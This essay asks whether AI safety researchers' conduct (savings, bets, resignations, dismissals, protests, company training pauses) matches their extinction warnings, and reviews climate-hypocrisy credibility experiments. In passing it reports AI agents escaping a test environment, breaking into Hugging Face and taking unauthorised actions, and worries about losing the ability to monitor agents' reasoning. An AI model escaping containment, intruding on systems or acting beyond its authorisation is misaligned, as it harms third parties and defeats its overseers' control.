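Some researchers have publicly answered Paul Bloom's question about retirement savings. In August 2025 Nate Soares told The Atlantic that he does not put money into a pension because he does not expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave the magazine a similar reason. He expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw a pension, if people are still here.

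Soares's choice fits his warnings, and it will hurt him if he is wrong. Hendrycks's is harder to interpret, because someone who expected AI to make everybody rich would also see little point in saving for retirement.

People who expect a catastrophe may still have children. Scott Alexander writes Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI escaping human control. In March 2023, he put the chance of catastrophe at about 33%, and within a year or so he became the father of twins. On his own estimate the children would probably live, so having them does not show that he made the number up.

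In the best-known bet on human extinction, Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in advance, and Yudkowsky owes him $200 in 2030 if humanity survives. If Yudkowsky kept the money as cash and inflation did not erode it, he would gain on average only if the chance of extinction by then were above 50%. If he could invest it for 13 years at 2% a year above inflation, it would grow to about $129, and the threshold would fall to about 35%. Taking the bet is therefore consistent with a high p(doom). But $100 is too little to be a strong test of anyone's belief, and Yudkowsky may have valued the publicity more than the money.

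These anecdotes are about a few prominent people, most of whom are unusually willing to discuss their fears. They are weak evidence of how ordinary safety researchers save money or plan families.

When a researcher entered the field can be evidence of whether they believe what they say. Joe Benton, who used to report to Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, writes that Hubinger means what he says about extinction and has worked on the problem for almost a decade, since long before language models made anyone rich. Benton may be biased in favour of his former manager, but a person who wanted only money or attention would have had little reason to choose AI safety in the 2010s.

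### Leaving a company

Geoffrey Hinton was 75 when he left Google, so he lost much less future income than a younger researcher would have done.

Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in the spring of 2024. Leike had jointly led the team responsible for controlling AI that is smarter than people. He wrote that the company had come to put new products ahead of safety, and his departure showed that he had lost faith in its leaders. But he soon joined Anthropic, which also develops frontier AI, and he still worked there when he signed the July 2026 letter.

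Kokotajlo risked more when he left OpenAI. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, and he wanted to be free to say so. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and he believed refusing would cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, or roughly 85% of his family's wealth. He refused anyway. OpenAI later gave up its power to take back such shares, so he kept them, but he could not have known that when he refused. Someone who only wanted to look concerned could have signed, kept the money and said nothing specific about OpenAI.

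Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 is an often cited but weaker example. In his letter, quoted in The Telegraph India's *Anthropic AI safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigns*, he wrote that the world was in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from many connected crises. He also wrote that he had seen how hard it was for people at Anthropic, himself included, to let their values govern their actions. He planned to write and perhaps study poetry. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, complained that the letter contained almost no specifics and said that such resignations are often advertisements for the person leaving or for their next company. Sharma's plans make a commercial motive seem unlikely, but nothing in the letter shows that fear of extinction was his main reason for leaving.

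Three safety researchers who left in the summer of 2026 were much clearer about AI. One of them, Benton, left Anthropic in late August, about ten days before Coxon's thread, so he was no longer an employee when he called Coxon's account accurate. He thinks AI companies may permanently disempower humanity within a few years, and that governments will lack the will to restrain them while the public cannot see what is happening inside. He was going to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and investigates accidents. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) quotes a post in which he said he wanted to inform the public from outside.

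Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR at about the same time. He had enjoyed his job and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. Engels thought there was a real but hard-to-measure chance of serious harm within five years, and he wanted to study whether existing safety methods were adequate. He probably gave up a lot of money, because METR has no shares to give its staff, while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public.

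Bilal Chughtai had left the same DeepMind safety group in July. *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (Abraham and Kalia, 2026) quotes his view that "we might be running out of time to avoid this outcome". He thought there was a safe path, but that companies would have to coordinate to end their "manic race". He planned to help more people start working on catastrophic risks.

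Landymore's suspicion applies to these departures in one respect, because Benton urged the public to demand independent assessments of AI companies and METR provides such assessments. But Benton and Engels could have earned more by keeping quiet at a frontier company. They are more likely to have joined METR because they believed in independent assessment than to have adopted that belief because of their new jobs.

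Other well-known departures had nothing to do with extinction. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI after accusing it of discouraging research that showed AI in a bad light. Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute about her work on bias. About a dozen Google employees resigned in 2018 over a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Counting everyone who has quit an AI company on principle would greatly overstate how many left because they feared extinction.

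Even safety researchers often leave one frontier company for another. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes how John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, went to Anthropic in August 2024 and then to the start-up Thinking Machines six months later. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, also went to Thinking Machines. Former OpenAI staff who were worried about safety had founded Anthropic. People who make these moves may sincerely think the new company is safer, but they give up little, and the race continues with one more competitor.

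### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three outspoken safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Balesni, while still an employee, had put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10%. Wang had written that it was hard to overstate the danger of speeding towards recursive self-improvement. Korbak had said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" to be allowed to say so.

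That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes posts in which he wrote that the company had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, without telling him what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had complained that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied. In their letter, the three researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according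 to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI's research leaders said there had been a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. They denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said they had championed the three researchers' voices and were "deeply sad" about the outcome.

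The researchers had sent the letter to several of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, on which Paul Christiano sits. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and protect open discussion with other safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, though Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it.

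An outsider cannot tell whose account is right. OpenAI has named a type of offence but no particular act, and Mowshowitz grants that the company may have legal or ethical reasons for silence. OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports. Aschenbrenner later said he was really dismissed for taking a security concern to the board.

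The dismissals do not show the researchers' conviction as Kokotajlo's refusal showed his, because they did not choose to lose their jobs, but they did choose to criticise their employer publicly, knowing that this might harm them. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, other employees do not know exactly what criticism the company permits, and some will probably say less. Their silence will then be even weaker evidence that they do not believe in the danger.

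### Blockades and hunger strikes

PauseAI does not allow its members to break the law in protest, so Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, who met through the group, helped found Stop AI. Its members have blocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters several times. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Reichstadter was awaiting trial with another member. An investigator for their public defender had served OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, with a subpoena while he was on stage, and Stop AI hoped a jury would hear about the risk of extinction.

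On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, calling on its managers and employees to stop their work. He took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Trazzi, the organiser of the marches, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later and stopped sooner. Neither company responded.

Trazzi had been an AI researcher, but Reichstadter was an experienced activist. In 2022 he had fasted for two weeks over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest a court ruling on abortion. His AI hunger strike is strong evidence that he was sincere, but we can learn little from it about researchers, most of whom would not fast for any cause.

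Elliot Callender, aged 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic in November 2026 and was on his tenth day by 2 December. According to Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, Callender wants the company to stop developing AI, spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and add a message headed "AI might kill everyone" to its products. He has said he will stop if his health falls below limits he has set, or if he finds a better use for his time. The second condition resembles the reason many researchers give for never protesting.

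Others joined him for parts of the strike. But Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, describes a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures. Researchers inside the companies can resign, a sacrifice that Reichstadter and Callender cannot make, and most of those who have made a large sacrifice have done so by resigning.

### What the companies gave up

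Some people who warn of extinction run AI companies or lead their research, and they can act through company policy. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model to only a limited number of organisations, because it judged the model too dangerous for wide commercial use. enikos.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later released a restricted version, Fable 5, but soon withdrew it at the US government's urging. The government approved a modified version at the end of June. Because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 under pressure, only the decision to limit Mythos is strong evidence of its leaders' own fears. Even in that case, the stated danger was to computer security rather than extinction.

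Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic for several weeks, after models acted without authorisation that summer. Mills and Sabin (2026) note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

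Some people in the industry credited the July letter with the pauses. It may have helped, but Altman had already described a pause in OpenAI's testing in the interview released the same day as the letter. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step. He wanted slowdowns to be predictable, industry-wide and verifiable by outsiders, rather than decided by each company after an accident.

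In late September OpenAI paused again after its agents behaved unexpectedly while searching government websites. In one case they posted public information elsewhere without being told to. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the company would resume only when confident in its new safeguards and expected to need more pauses.

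In October, in the documents for its stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed a longer delay. It had put off training its next flagship model for more than a month to protect the model's weights and other intellectual property from theft, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses month-long training pause, AI security breaches in IPO filing*. A company would want to prevent such theft even if it saw no risk of extinction. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. It warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

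The companies accepted delays of some weeks after a specific failure, but they stayed in a race that their leaders publicly call dangerous. OpenAI started training its more powerful new model soon after its first pause. Anthropic has dropped a pledge to halt development if it cannot control the risks of its models, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Davis adds that Anthropic's listing documents described its technology as having passed a threshold that called for precautions against recursive self-improvement.

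### How large a share took part?

Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, compared the number of people who had signed the July letter with the number of employees LinkedIn listed for three companies on 28 July.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and other Google staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
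| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

Jasmine Wang later counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of everyone at the frontier companies. That would imply a total workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000, well below Trask's figure for three companies alone. The estimates may not conflict if Wang meant only technical staff. LinkedIn's totals include people such as lawyers and salespeople, who may have no strong opinion about recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz also observes that far more than 4% of the best-known people in the industry signed.

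Anthropic's share was about five times Google's. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, so this could reflect a real difference in belief, but its employees also knew that their chief executive agreed with them. A Google employee's signature is probably somewhat better evidence of conviction than an Anthropic employee's, because it was less likely to win approval at work.

The overall share of staff who signed does not show how many believers failed to act. If 40% of staff at the three companies seriously fear extinction, only a tenth of them signed, even if every signatory shares that fear. If just 5% of staff have that fear, up to four-fifths of them may have signed.

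The share of sincere people who sign affects how much not signing should count against a researcher who warns about AI. Suppose a listener is 80% sure that the researcher is sincere and assumes that insincere people never sign. If only a tenth of sincere people sign, learning that this researcher did not should lower the listener's confidence to 78%. If four-fifths of sincere people sign, it should fall to 44%. Nobody can tell which figure is closer without knowing how many employees fear extinction.

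Resignations are far rarer than signatures. Coxon, Benton, Engels and Chughtai all left Anthropic or Google DeepMind between July and September 2026 and gave the danger of AI as a reason. By Trask's figures, they were about one in 4,000 of the two companies' staff. The proportion among safety researchers must be much higher, because three of the four came from small safety teams. Others may have left for the same reason without saying so publicly. Benton had planned to explain his departure "at some point" and did so when he did only because of Coxon, and Chughtai left in July but did not publicly explain why until later.

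## Do audiences trust experts less when their conduct does not match their warnings?

Researchers may lose trust when their conduct does not match their warnings, whether or not they are sincere. The closest experiments concern climate researchers, who also warn of a danger to everyone and whose critics also say they don't live as if they believed it. Shahzeen Attari, who studies how people use energy, describes in Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* a seminar where an audience member asked why anyone should listen to her when she had flown there. She thought her travel had nothing to do with her findings. She, David Krantz and Elke Weber have measured whether this kind of conduct matters to listeners.

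### The climate researcher with the large house

In their first experiment, published in 2016, Americans taking an online survey read about a talk in which a fictional leading climate researcher advised the audience to fly less, use less energy at home and take public transport. Each person then read one of 18 versions of the story, picked at random. In some, the speaker had a large home with high energy bills, and had neither switched to a slightly more expensive green supplier nor bought efficient appliances. In others, the speaker had a modest home and had done both. Further versions described how often the speaker flew. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) reports about 3,000 participants, while Inside Climate News' *Climate Scientists' Personal Carbon Footprints Come Under Scrutiny* reports about 5,000.

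In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019), participants said how far they agreed with six statements about a speaker, such as that the speaker's advocacy was sincere and that the advice was good. The researchers combined the answers into a credibility score from −1 to +1. When a question from the audience brought out the speaker's home energy use, the frugal speaker averaged +0.55 and the wasteful one 0.00, roughly the difference between agreeing that the speaker is credible and having no opinion either way.

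The frugal speaker did better both among people who called climate change very important to them and among people who said it was not important, so the effect probably did not come only from people looking for an excuse to ignore the message. The speaker's sex made little difference.

Flying hurt the speaker's credibility less than a wasteful home did, which surprised Attari, because flights usually make up much more of a researcher's carbon footprint. She suspects that listeners see flying as something the job requires. In one version, the speaker said that the job required it, while admitting that the flights harmed the climate. Listeners apparently judged the speaker more on whether they had a choice than on how much carbon dioxide they emitted. A speaker who bought carbon offsets regained some credibility, but not all.

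Nearly 90% of the listeners who found the speaker most credible said they would save energy at home, compared with fewer than 30% of those who found the speaker least credible. Listeners' plans may also have influenced how credible they found the speaker, since a person who already meant to save energy would probably warm to a speaker who recommended it.

### Does the speaker's house affect support for laws?

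In May 2017 Attari and colleagues repeated the home-energy comparison with 3,646 American adults. This time the speaker also recommended one of six public policies, such as a carbon tax, more nuclear power or better public transport. The credibility scores were close to the earlier ones, at +0.51 for the frugal speaker and +0.07 for the wasteful one.

Support for the policies fell much less. On a five-point scale, it was about 0.2 points lower when the speaker was wasteful, as if one listener in five had moved down one point. Support was lower for five of the six policies. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the gap was only 0.07 points, small enough to be chance. On average, listeners who heard about the wasteful speaker still did not oppose any of the policies.

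The difference in size may be partly because two of the six credibility statements were about the speaker's conduct, namely whether it matched his advice and whether there were good reasons for it. A wasteful speaker was bound to score badly on the first, even among participants who did not doubt his science. But the ratings on those two statements would each have had to fall by more than two and a half steps out of a possible four to explain the whole drop in the score, so ratings of the speaker's sincerity or expertise probably fell as well.

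The experiment also had no version in which listeners heard nothing about the speaker's home, so it cannot separate a penalty for waste from a reward for thrift. The distinction matters for AI researchers because most listeners don't know how a given researcher lives or which letters they have signed. If the gap is mainly a reward, a researcher whose conduct is unknown misses only the extra credibility they might have earned.

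### Speakers who reform, and speakers who go much further

In a separate experiment with 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues tested whether a speaker who had lost credibility could regain it. Some participants learned that the speaker used to fly all over the world but now flew only twice a year, or had given up flying. Others learned that he used to waste energy at home but had since changed his light bulbs and thermostat settings, or had moved to a smaller house and put solar panels on the roof. Speakers who had reformed, even partially, were about as credible as those in the 2016 experiment who had always had a small footprint.

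An AI researcher who resigns might benefit in the same way, and Coxon's very large audience suggests that people will at least listen. But the comparison is imperfect because a scientist who stops flying stops adding to the harm, while the models Coxon helped train remained in operation after he left.

Listeners may also dislike a speaker whose conduct is too good. Psychologists use the term do-gooder derogation for criticising someone whose virtue makes you feel worse about yourself. Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, tested for this with 2,204 American participants. The participants read about Katherine Branner, who recommended a fully renewable electricity plan that cost about 10% more. Half read that she was a leading scientist giving a talk, and half that she was a neighbour they met on the way home.

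Branner lived in one of three ways. The unsustainable Branner had only thought about signing up for the plan, had one of the least efficient homes in the country and ate a lot of meat. The moderate one had signed up, had a home of average efficiency and had cut down on meat and flights. The strict one had also signed up, had a home in the top 1% for efficiency, ate no meat or cheese and never flew.

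| Speaker and lifestyle | Credibility (−1 to +1) | Listener's interest in the plan (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist, unsustainable | 0.18 | 2.57 |
| Scientist, moderate | 0.56 | 3.08 |
| Scientist, strict | 0.57 | 2.97 |
| Neighbour, unsustainable | 0.31 | 2.87 |
| Neighbour, moderate | 0.59 | 3.05 |
| Neighbour, strict | 0.56 | 2.95 |

Inconsistency hurt the scientist more than the neighbour. The unsustainable scientist drew half a point less interest than the moderate one, compared with a gap of less than a fifth of a point for the neighbour. Sparkman and Attari suggest that people hold experts to a higher standard. Expertise did not offset this, since listeners found the neighbour slightly more credible overall.

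Listeners found the strict Branner no more credible than the moderate one and were slightly less interested in her plan, though that difference could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that extreme virtue repels people. It is much better evidence that moderate effort is enough, which would help a researcher who is willing to sign a letter but not to go on hunger strike.

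### A later test with politicians and co-workers

*Climate Hypocrisy Attacks Are Bipartisan, but Their Impact Is Unequal* (Niella, Navajas and Deroy, 2025) reports two experiments on how people judge the conduct itself. In the first, 256 Americans read stories such as one about Sofia, who drove her car every day for a month. Half of them also read that she had told her co-workers to stop driving and cycle instead. Participants rated the harmful acts from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). On average, they rated the acts as acceptable (4.44) when the characters had given no such advice and as wrong (2.53) when they had.

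The second experiment used invented social media posts accusing politicians of acts such as promoting the fossil fuel industry. The 706 participants also judged these acts more harshly when the politician had campaigned for the climate, but the gap was only about a third as large as in the first experiment (3.49 against 2.83).

In both experiments, the penalty for hypocrisy shrank as participants' support for climate policies rose. The strongest supporters cared about the harm but hardly at all about whether the person had preached against it. This does not necessarily conflict with the 2016 finding that a wasteful speaker lost credibility among both concerned and unconcerned listeners, because the two teams measured different things. Someone who thinks driving to work is equally wrong for everybody may still doubt the sincerity of a driver who tells others to cycle.

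Niella and colleagues also asked participants to divide an imaginary $100 between an environmental charity, a group that disputes the danger of climate change, and a charity with no position on it. They promised to carry out one participant's choice with real money. Reading about a hypocrite made people angrier and more frustrated, but it did not change how they divided the money. This was a weak test of whether hypocrisy damages a cause, because none of the charities was connected to the politicians.

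### Why deeds can be more convincing than words

In 2009 Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture evolves, proposed an explanation for why people pay so much attention to what a speaker does. We learn many of our beliefs from other people, who may be lying, so it is safer to learn from someone who does things that would be foolish if they did not hold the belief. Henrich called such acts credibility-enhancing displays. His standard example is a person who says that a wild mushroom is safe and then eats it, which someone who was lying would not do.

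The idea is close to that of a costly signal, though Henrich focuses on what the learner picks up. In the reverse of his example, someone who calls a mushroom deadly and then eats it gives the learner good reason to doubt the warning. Building AI looks like eating the mushroom to anyone who thinks the work adds to the danger. A safety researcher such as Evan Hubinger would presumably say that his work is meant to reduce the danger, and a listener's trust may depend on whether that seems plausible.

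In *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues tested Henrich's theory on a campaign to get people in Connecticut to install rooftop solar panels. Each town had a volunteer organiser, and most organisers did not buy panels through the campaign. The published version (2018) covers 58 towns with 1.4 million residents. It found that organisers who did buy panels through the campaign recruited 62.8% more residents than those who did not.

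The organisers who bought panels may have been keener, or their towns may have had better installers. To check, the researchers compared organisers whose roofs were suitable for panels with those whose roofs were too shaded or otherwise unsuitable. A bad roof stops an organiser from buying panels but should not make them less enthusiastic. Those who could buy panels still had an advantage. This is stronger evidence than a survey because the residents were spending money on their own homes.

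The researchers then ran online experiments in which they randomly varied what the organiser had done. In one, 200 participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to install solar panels. The average was 5.06 if the organiser had installed them and 3.97 if he had not. The researchers later found a similar but smaller effect for four habits rarer than solar power, such as buying only second-hand goods and replacing a lawn with more sustainable plants.

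Their most revealing experiment separated the organiser's actions from his beliefs. Each of 399 participants read that they had accidentally overheard the organiser speaking in confidence, either praising solar panels or saying that the panels were not worth having. Once participants knew what he believed, his actions had little effect on their willingness to install panels. Willingness averaged 4.89 when he had not bought panels but privately believed in them, and 2.46 when he had bought them but privately thought they were useless.

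People followed the advice of the organiser who recommended panels without buying any, if they were sure that he meant it. This is a problem for the simplest explanation, that listeners punish hypocrites by ignoring them. Actions matter mostly because listeners normally can't see what a speaker believes.

If audiences treat AI researchers the same way, good evidence of what researchers say in private should matter more than whether they resign. Coxon's report of what executives say in private is this kind of evidence. But participants in the solar experiment had to accept the overheard conversation as fact, while readers of Coxon's thread could suspect it was marketing.

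Sparkman and Attari mention another way inaction can mislead an audience. Just as people in a room filling with smoke tend to stay put if nobody else moves, listeners who see experts living as usual may conclude that there is no emergency. A listener could draw this conclusion about AI even while thinking that the researchers are honest.

### Why people dislike hypocrites

Listeners may also dislike the speaker on moral grounds. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argues that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. Someone who condemns cheating implies that they don't cheat, and if they do, they have gained a good reputation by deceiving others.

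The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the five studies behind this argument. In the first, 619 people read stories about misconduct such as doping in a track team or cheating in a chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only if they did not know how that character behaved. In the second, condemning misconduct improved a character's reputation more than plainly stating that he or she did not engage in it.

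In the next study, participants judged people who illegally downloaded music. They thought worse of someone who condemned the practice than of someone who falsely denied doing it, even though the hypocrite had said nothing untrue about their own conduct.

The researchers then tested "honest hypocrites", who condemn a practice but admit that they sometimes do it themselves. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet about it. In the last study, admitting to a different, equally serious offence did not make participants more forgiving, so an admission helped only when it corrected the false impression that the hypocrite avoided the practice they condemned.

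Some researchers at AI companies resemble honest hypocrites. Joe Carlsmith, for example, set out his objections to Anthropic when he announced that he was joining it, so he did not let readers infer from his criticism that he would refuse to work there. The evidence about music downloads and cheating suggests that readers would hold his job against him no more than if he had given no warning.

Experts who admit that their conduct doesn't match their warnings are no longer deceiving anyone, but people may still object strongly to the harm. A listener who thinks that Carlsmith is helping to endanger their children still has that grievance, however candid he is. Cal Newport became angrier at Anthropic's staff when he decided that they meant what they said.

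O'Connor, Effron and Lucas discuss a rival theory in *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*, that people see hypocrisy when someone enjoys moral benefits they do not deserve. If so, admitting the inconsistency may not be enough to avoid seeming hypocritical. When the public admires a safety researcher for worrying about humanity while the researcher's work speeds up the AI race, the admiration may seem unearned even though the researcher has hidden nothing.

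The dislike also seems to depend on how firmly the speaker took a position. *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes research in which people who acted against a belief looked more hypocritical if they had expressed it confidently than if they had expressed doubt. The researchers attribute this to surprise. A researcher who gives a 10% chance of extinction and keeps a job at an AI company should therefore seem less hypocritical than one who gives 99% and does the same, but only if listeners notice the number.

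*When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?* (Jordan and Sommers, 2022), a review of the research, concludes that people only sometimes judge hypocrites more harshly than other wrongdoers. *When hypocrisy is rewarded* (2021) reports that people put more trust in speakers who said lying is never acceptable and then lied than in speakers who said it is sometimes acceptable and acted accordingly. A summary of related work for SPSP concludes that admitting to moral nuance hurts people more than hypocrisy does.

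This suggests that people may not gain trust by bringing their principles into line with their jobs. An engineer might say that building superintelligence is acceptable if a worse company would otherwise build it first. The engineer's work is consistent with that principle, but an audience might prefer a colleague who says that nobody should build it and builds it anyway. The result may not extend to such an unusual job, because the experiments were about honesty, a rule that nearly everyone shares and breaks.

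### Who makes the charge

Climate researchers hear accusations of hypocrisy from both sides. Gunster, Fleet and colleagues (2018), in *Why Don't You Act Like You Believe It?*, found that both progressive supporters and conservative opponents of climate action accuse people of hypocrisy. The philosopher Beck (2023) argues that the charge is harder to deflect when it comes from people who want the same policies as the accused. If only lobbyists trying to delay action made it, the accused could change the subject by pointing to the lobbyists' own misconduct.

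Opponents can accuse experts of hypocrisy whether or not the charge is true. Soon after the 2016 experiment appeared, Anthony Watts, a prominent critic of mainstream climate science, published what he said were aerial photographs of six climate scientists' homes. He called the scientists hypocrites because he could see no solar panels. According to Inside Climate News, three replied that they had panels that the pictures did not show, and another, Michael Mann, said he paid extra for wind power.

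Watts also published pictures of his own solar panels and electric car. By the standard he applied to the scientists, he would have been a convincing advocate of climate action. Audiences can easily misread conduct, because people can buy solar panels to save money and scientists can buy wind power without any visible sign of it. Audiences can misread AI researchers too, since outsiders can't tell a person who quietly turned down a job at a frontier company for moral reasons from someone who was never offered one.

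Both Bryan Caplan, who dismisses the warnings about AI, and Holly Elmore, who shares the researchers' fears, have also accused researchers of hypocrisy. Opponents who make this charge encourage the public to stop worrying, while allies are demanding that the researcher do more, which makes sense only if the danger is real. People who hear only the word "hypocrite" may miss this difference, so allies who make the charge in public risk discrediting the warning as well as the researcher.

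Attari once advised climate researchers to defend themselves against such critics by saving energy, but later called this advice incomplete, because there is always more a person could give up. She is a vegetarian, lives close to work and has declined some trips, but giving up flying would probably harm her career and keep her from family and friends. She now recommends that researchers do what they can and talk about it before anyone asks.

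### Does the climate result apply to AI?

The fictional climate researcher tells listeners to use less energy but does not cut his own use. Most AI researchers who warn of extinction ask governments to regulate or companies to slow down. They ask nothing similar of the public, since hardly any of their listeners could train a frontier model. Listeners therefore have no sacrifice to resent, and the researcher has not broken a rule he set for them.

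The finding about climate laws doesn't resolve this objection. The speaker in that experiment asked for government action, but in every version he also advised the audience to fly less and save energy at home. Listeners could have judged him less credible for ignoring his own advice, then let their annoyance lower their support for the policy. The experiment doesn't show how they would have treated a speaker with a large house who asked only for a carbon tax.

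Working at an AI company is more like having a large carbon footprint than failing to protest is, because the job and the footprint can both add to the harm. None of the climate experiments tested reactions to a scientist who has a small carbon footprint but never joins a demonstration. Their results therefore have some bearing on Coxon before he resigned, but very little on an academic who warns of extinction and does not protest. Other researchers have studied how audiences respond to scientists who do campaign.

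The comparison with climate researchers is uncertain even for people who work at AI companies. Listeners could reasonably be harsher on a talented engineer, who might noticeably speed up the AI race, than on a climate researcher, whose house makes almost no difference to the climate. However, listeners were fairly lenient about climate researchers' flying, apparently because it came with the job. They might be as lenient with a safety researcher who needs access to dangerous models, but they are unlikely to be with someone whose whole job is to make models more powerful.

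The wasteful climate researcher had also neglected easy remedies, such as switching to a supplier that cost slightly more. Listeners probably learned more about his priorities from this than they would have from his refusal to sell the house. A closer match in AI would be an engineer who works on more powerful models, says that they could kill everyone, and will not sign a letter asking for the option to slow down. The experiments are a poor guide to how people would judge someone who signed but kept a salary and shares worth millions.

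These experiments also do not show whether hypocrisy makes the danger itself seem smaller. Attari and colleagues asked participants whether climate change was happening, but used the answers to explain why some people trusted the speaker more than others did. They did not report whether a wasteful speaker made anyone doubt global warming. Even if he did not, a hypocritical AI researcher might make people doubt the risk from AI. Most Americans have heard about climate change from many sources for decades, so one hypocritical speaker probably would not change their minds. Someone who first heard about extinction from AI in Coxon's thread had much less other information to rely on.

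Researchers may lose some trust by asking for change, even if their conduct matches their warnings. *Preregistration* (2026), the plan for a large American study of how to strengthen trust in climate scientists, cites research in which people trusted the scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change. The planned study will compare 20 approaches, such as explaining peer review or describing scientists' work in their communities. None of the 20 involves telling people that climate scientists follow their own advice, although the earlier experiments suggest that this could help.

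Most of this evidence comes from paid online participants who read a few paragraphs about an invented person. In the 2017 experiment, about 40% were liberal and only 14% conservative, and their median age was 34. Participants learned one striking fact about the speaker and gave their opinion minutes later. A real audience would probably hear that fact among many others, or never hear it. Attari and colleagues also do not know how long the effect lasts, and people who say they will save energy or support a tax may not do so.

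The Connecticut campaign is the exception, because it recorded what residents actually bought. But its organisers could easily have done what they asked of their neighbours, so the campaign is a less suitable model for an AI researcher who asks a government for a treaty.

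## Does protesting make a scientist more or less credible?

Researchers who warn of extinction may seem insincere if they don't protest and biased if they do. Climate scientists have argued over this problem for years. Wyatt, Gardner and Thierry (2024) argue in *Actions speak louder than words* that publishing and advising have not brought change fast enough, so scientists must act on their warnings. Their opponents reply that people listen to scientists because they seem impartial, and may stop listening if scientists take sides.

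In surveys, most people say they want scientists to be involved in policy. According to Scientific American, a 2021 study by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed about 900 people in the United States and Germany and found that 74% of the Americans and 70% of the Germans wanted climate scientists to campaign for particular climate policies. Respondents thought that a scientist who did so was less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy. Support was lower in a 2024 Pew survey that asked a broader question. Only 51% of Americans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates, including 67% of Democrats but 35% of Republicans.

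People may not react to a particular scientist in the way their stated preferences suggest. Several teams have tested this by describing scientists to members of the public and varying what the scientists do. Most of the scientists were environmental researchers, and none worked on AI.

### Taking a position

In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of Dave Wilson, an invented climate scientist, and one of his Facebook posts, which might discuss policy options, urge people to act or recommend a particular policy. In the results, published in 2017, five of the six kinds of advocacy did not harm Wilson's credibility or that of his colleagues, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*. The exception was a post about building new nuclear power plants, as Pacific Standard's *Scientists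 Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports.

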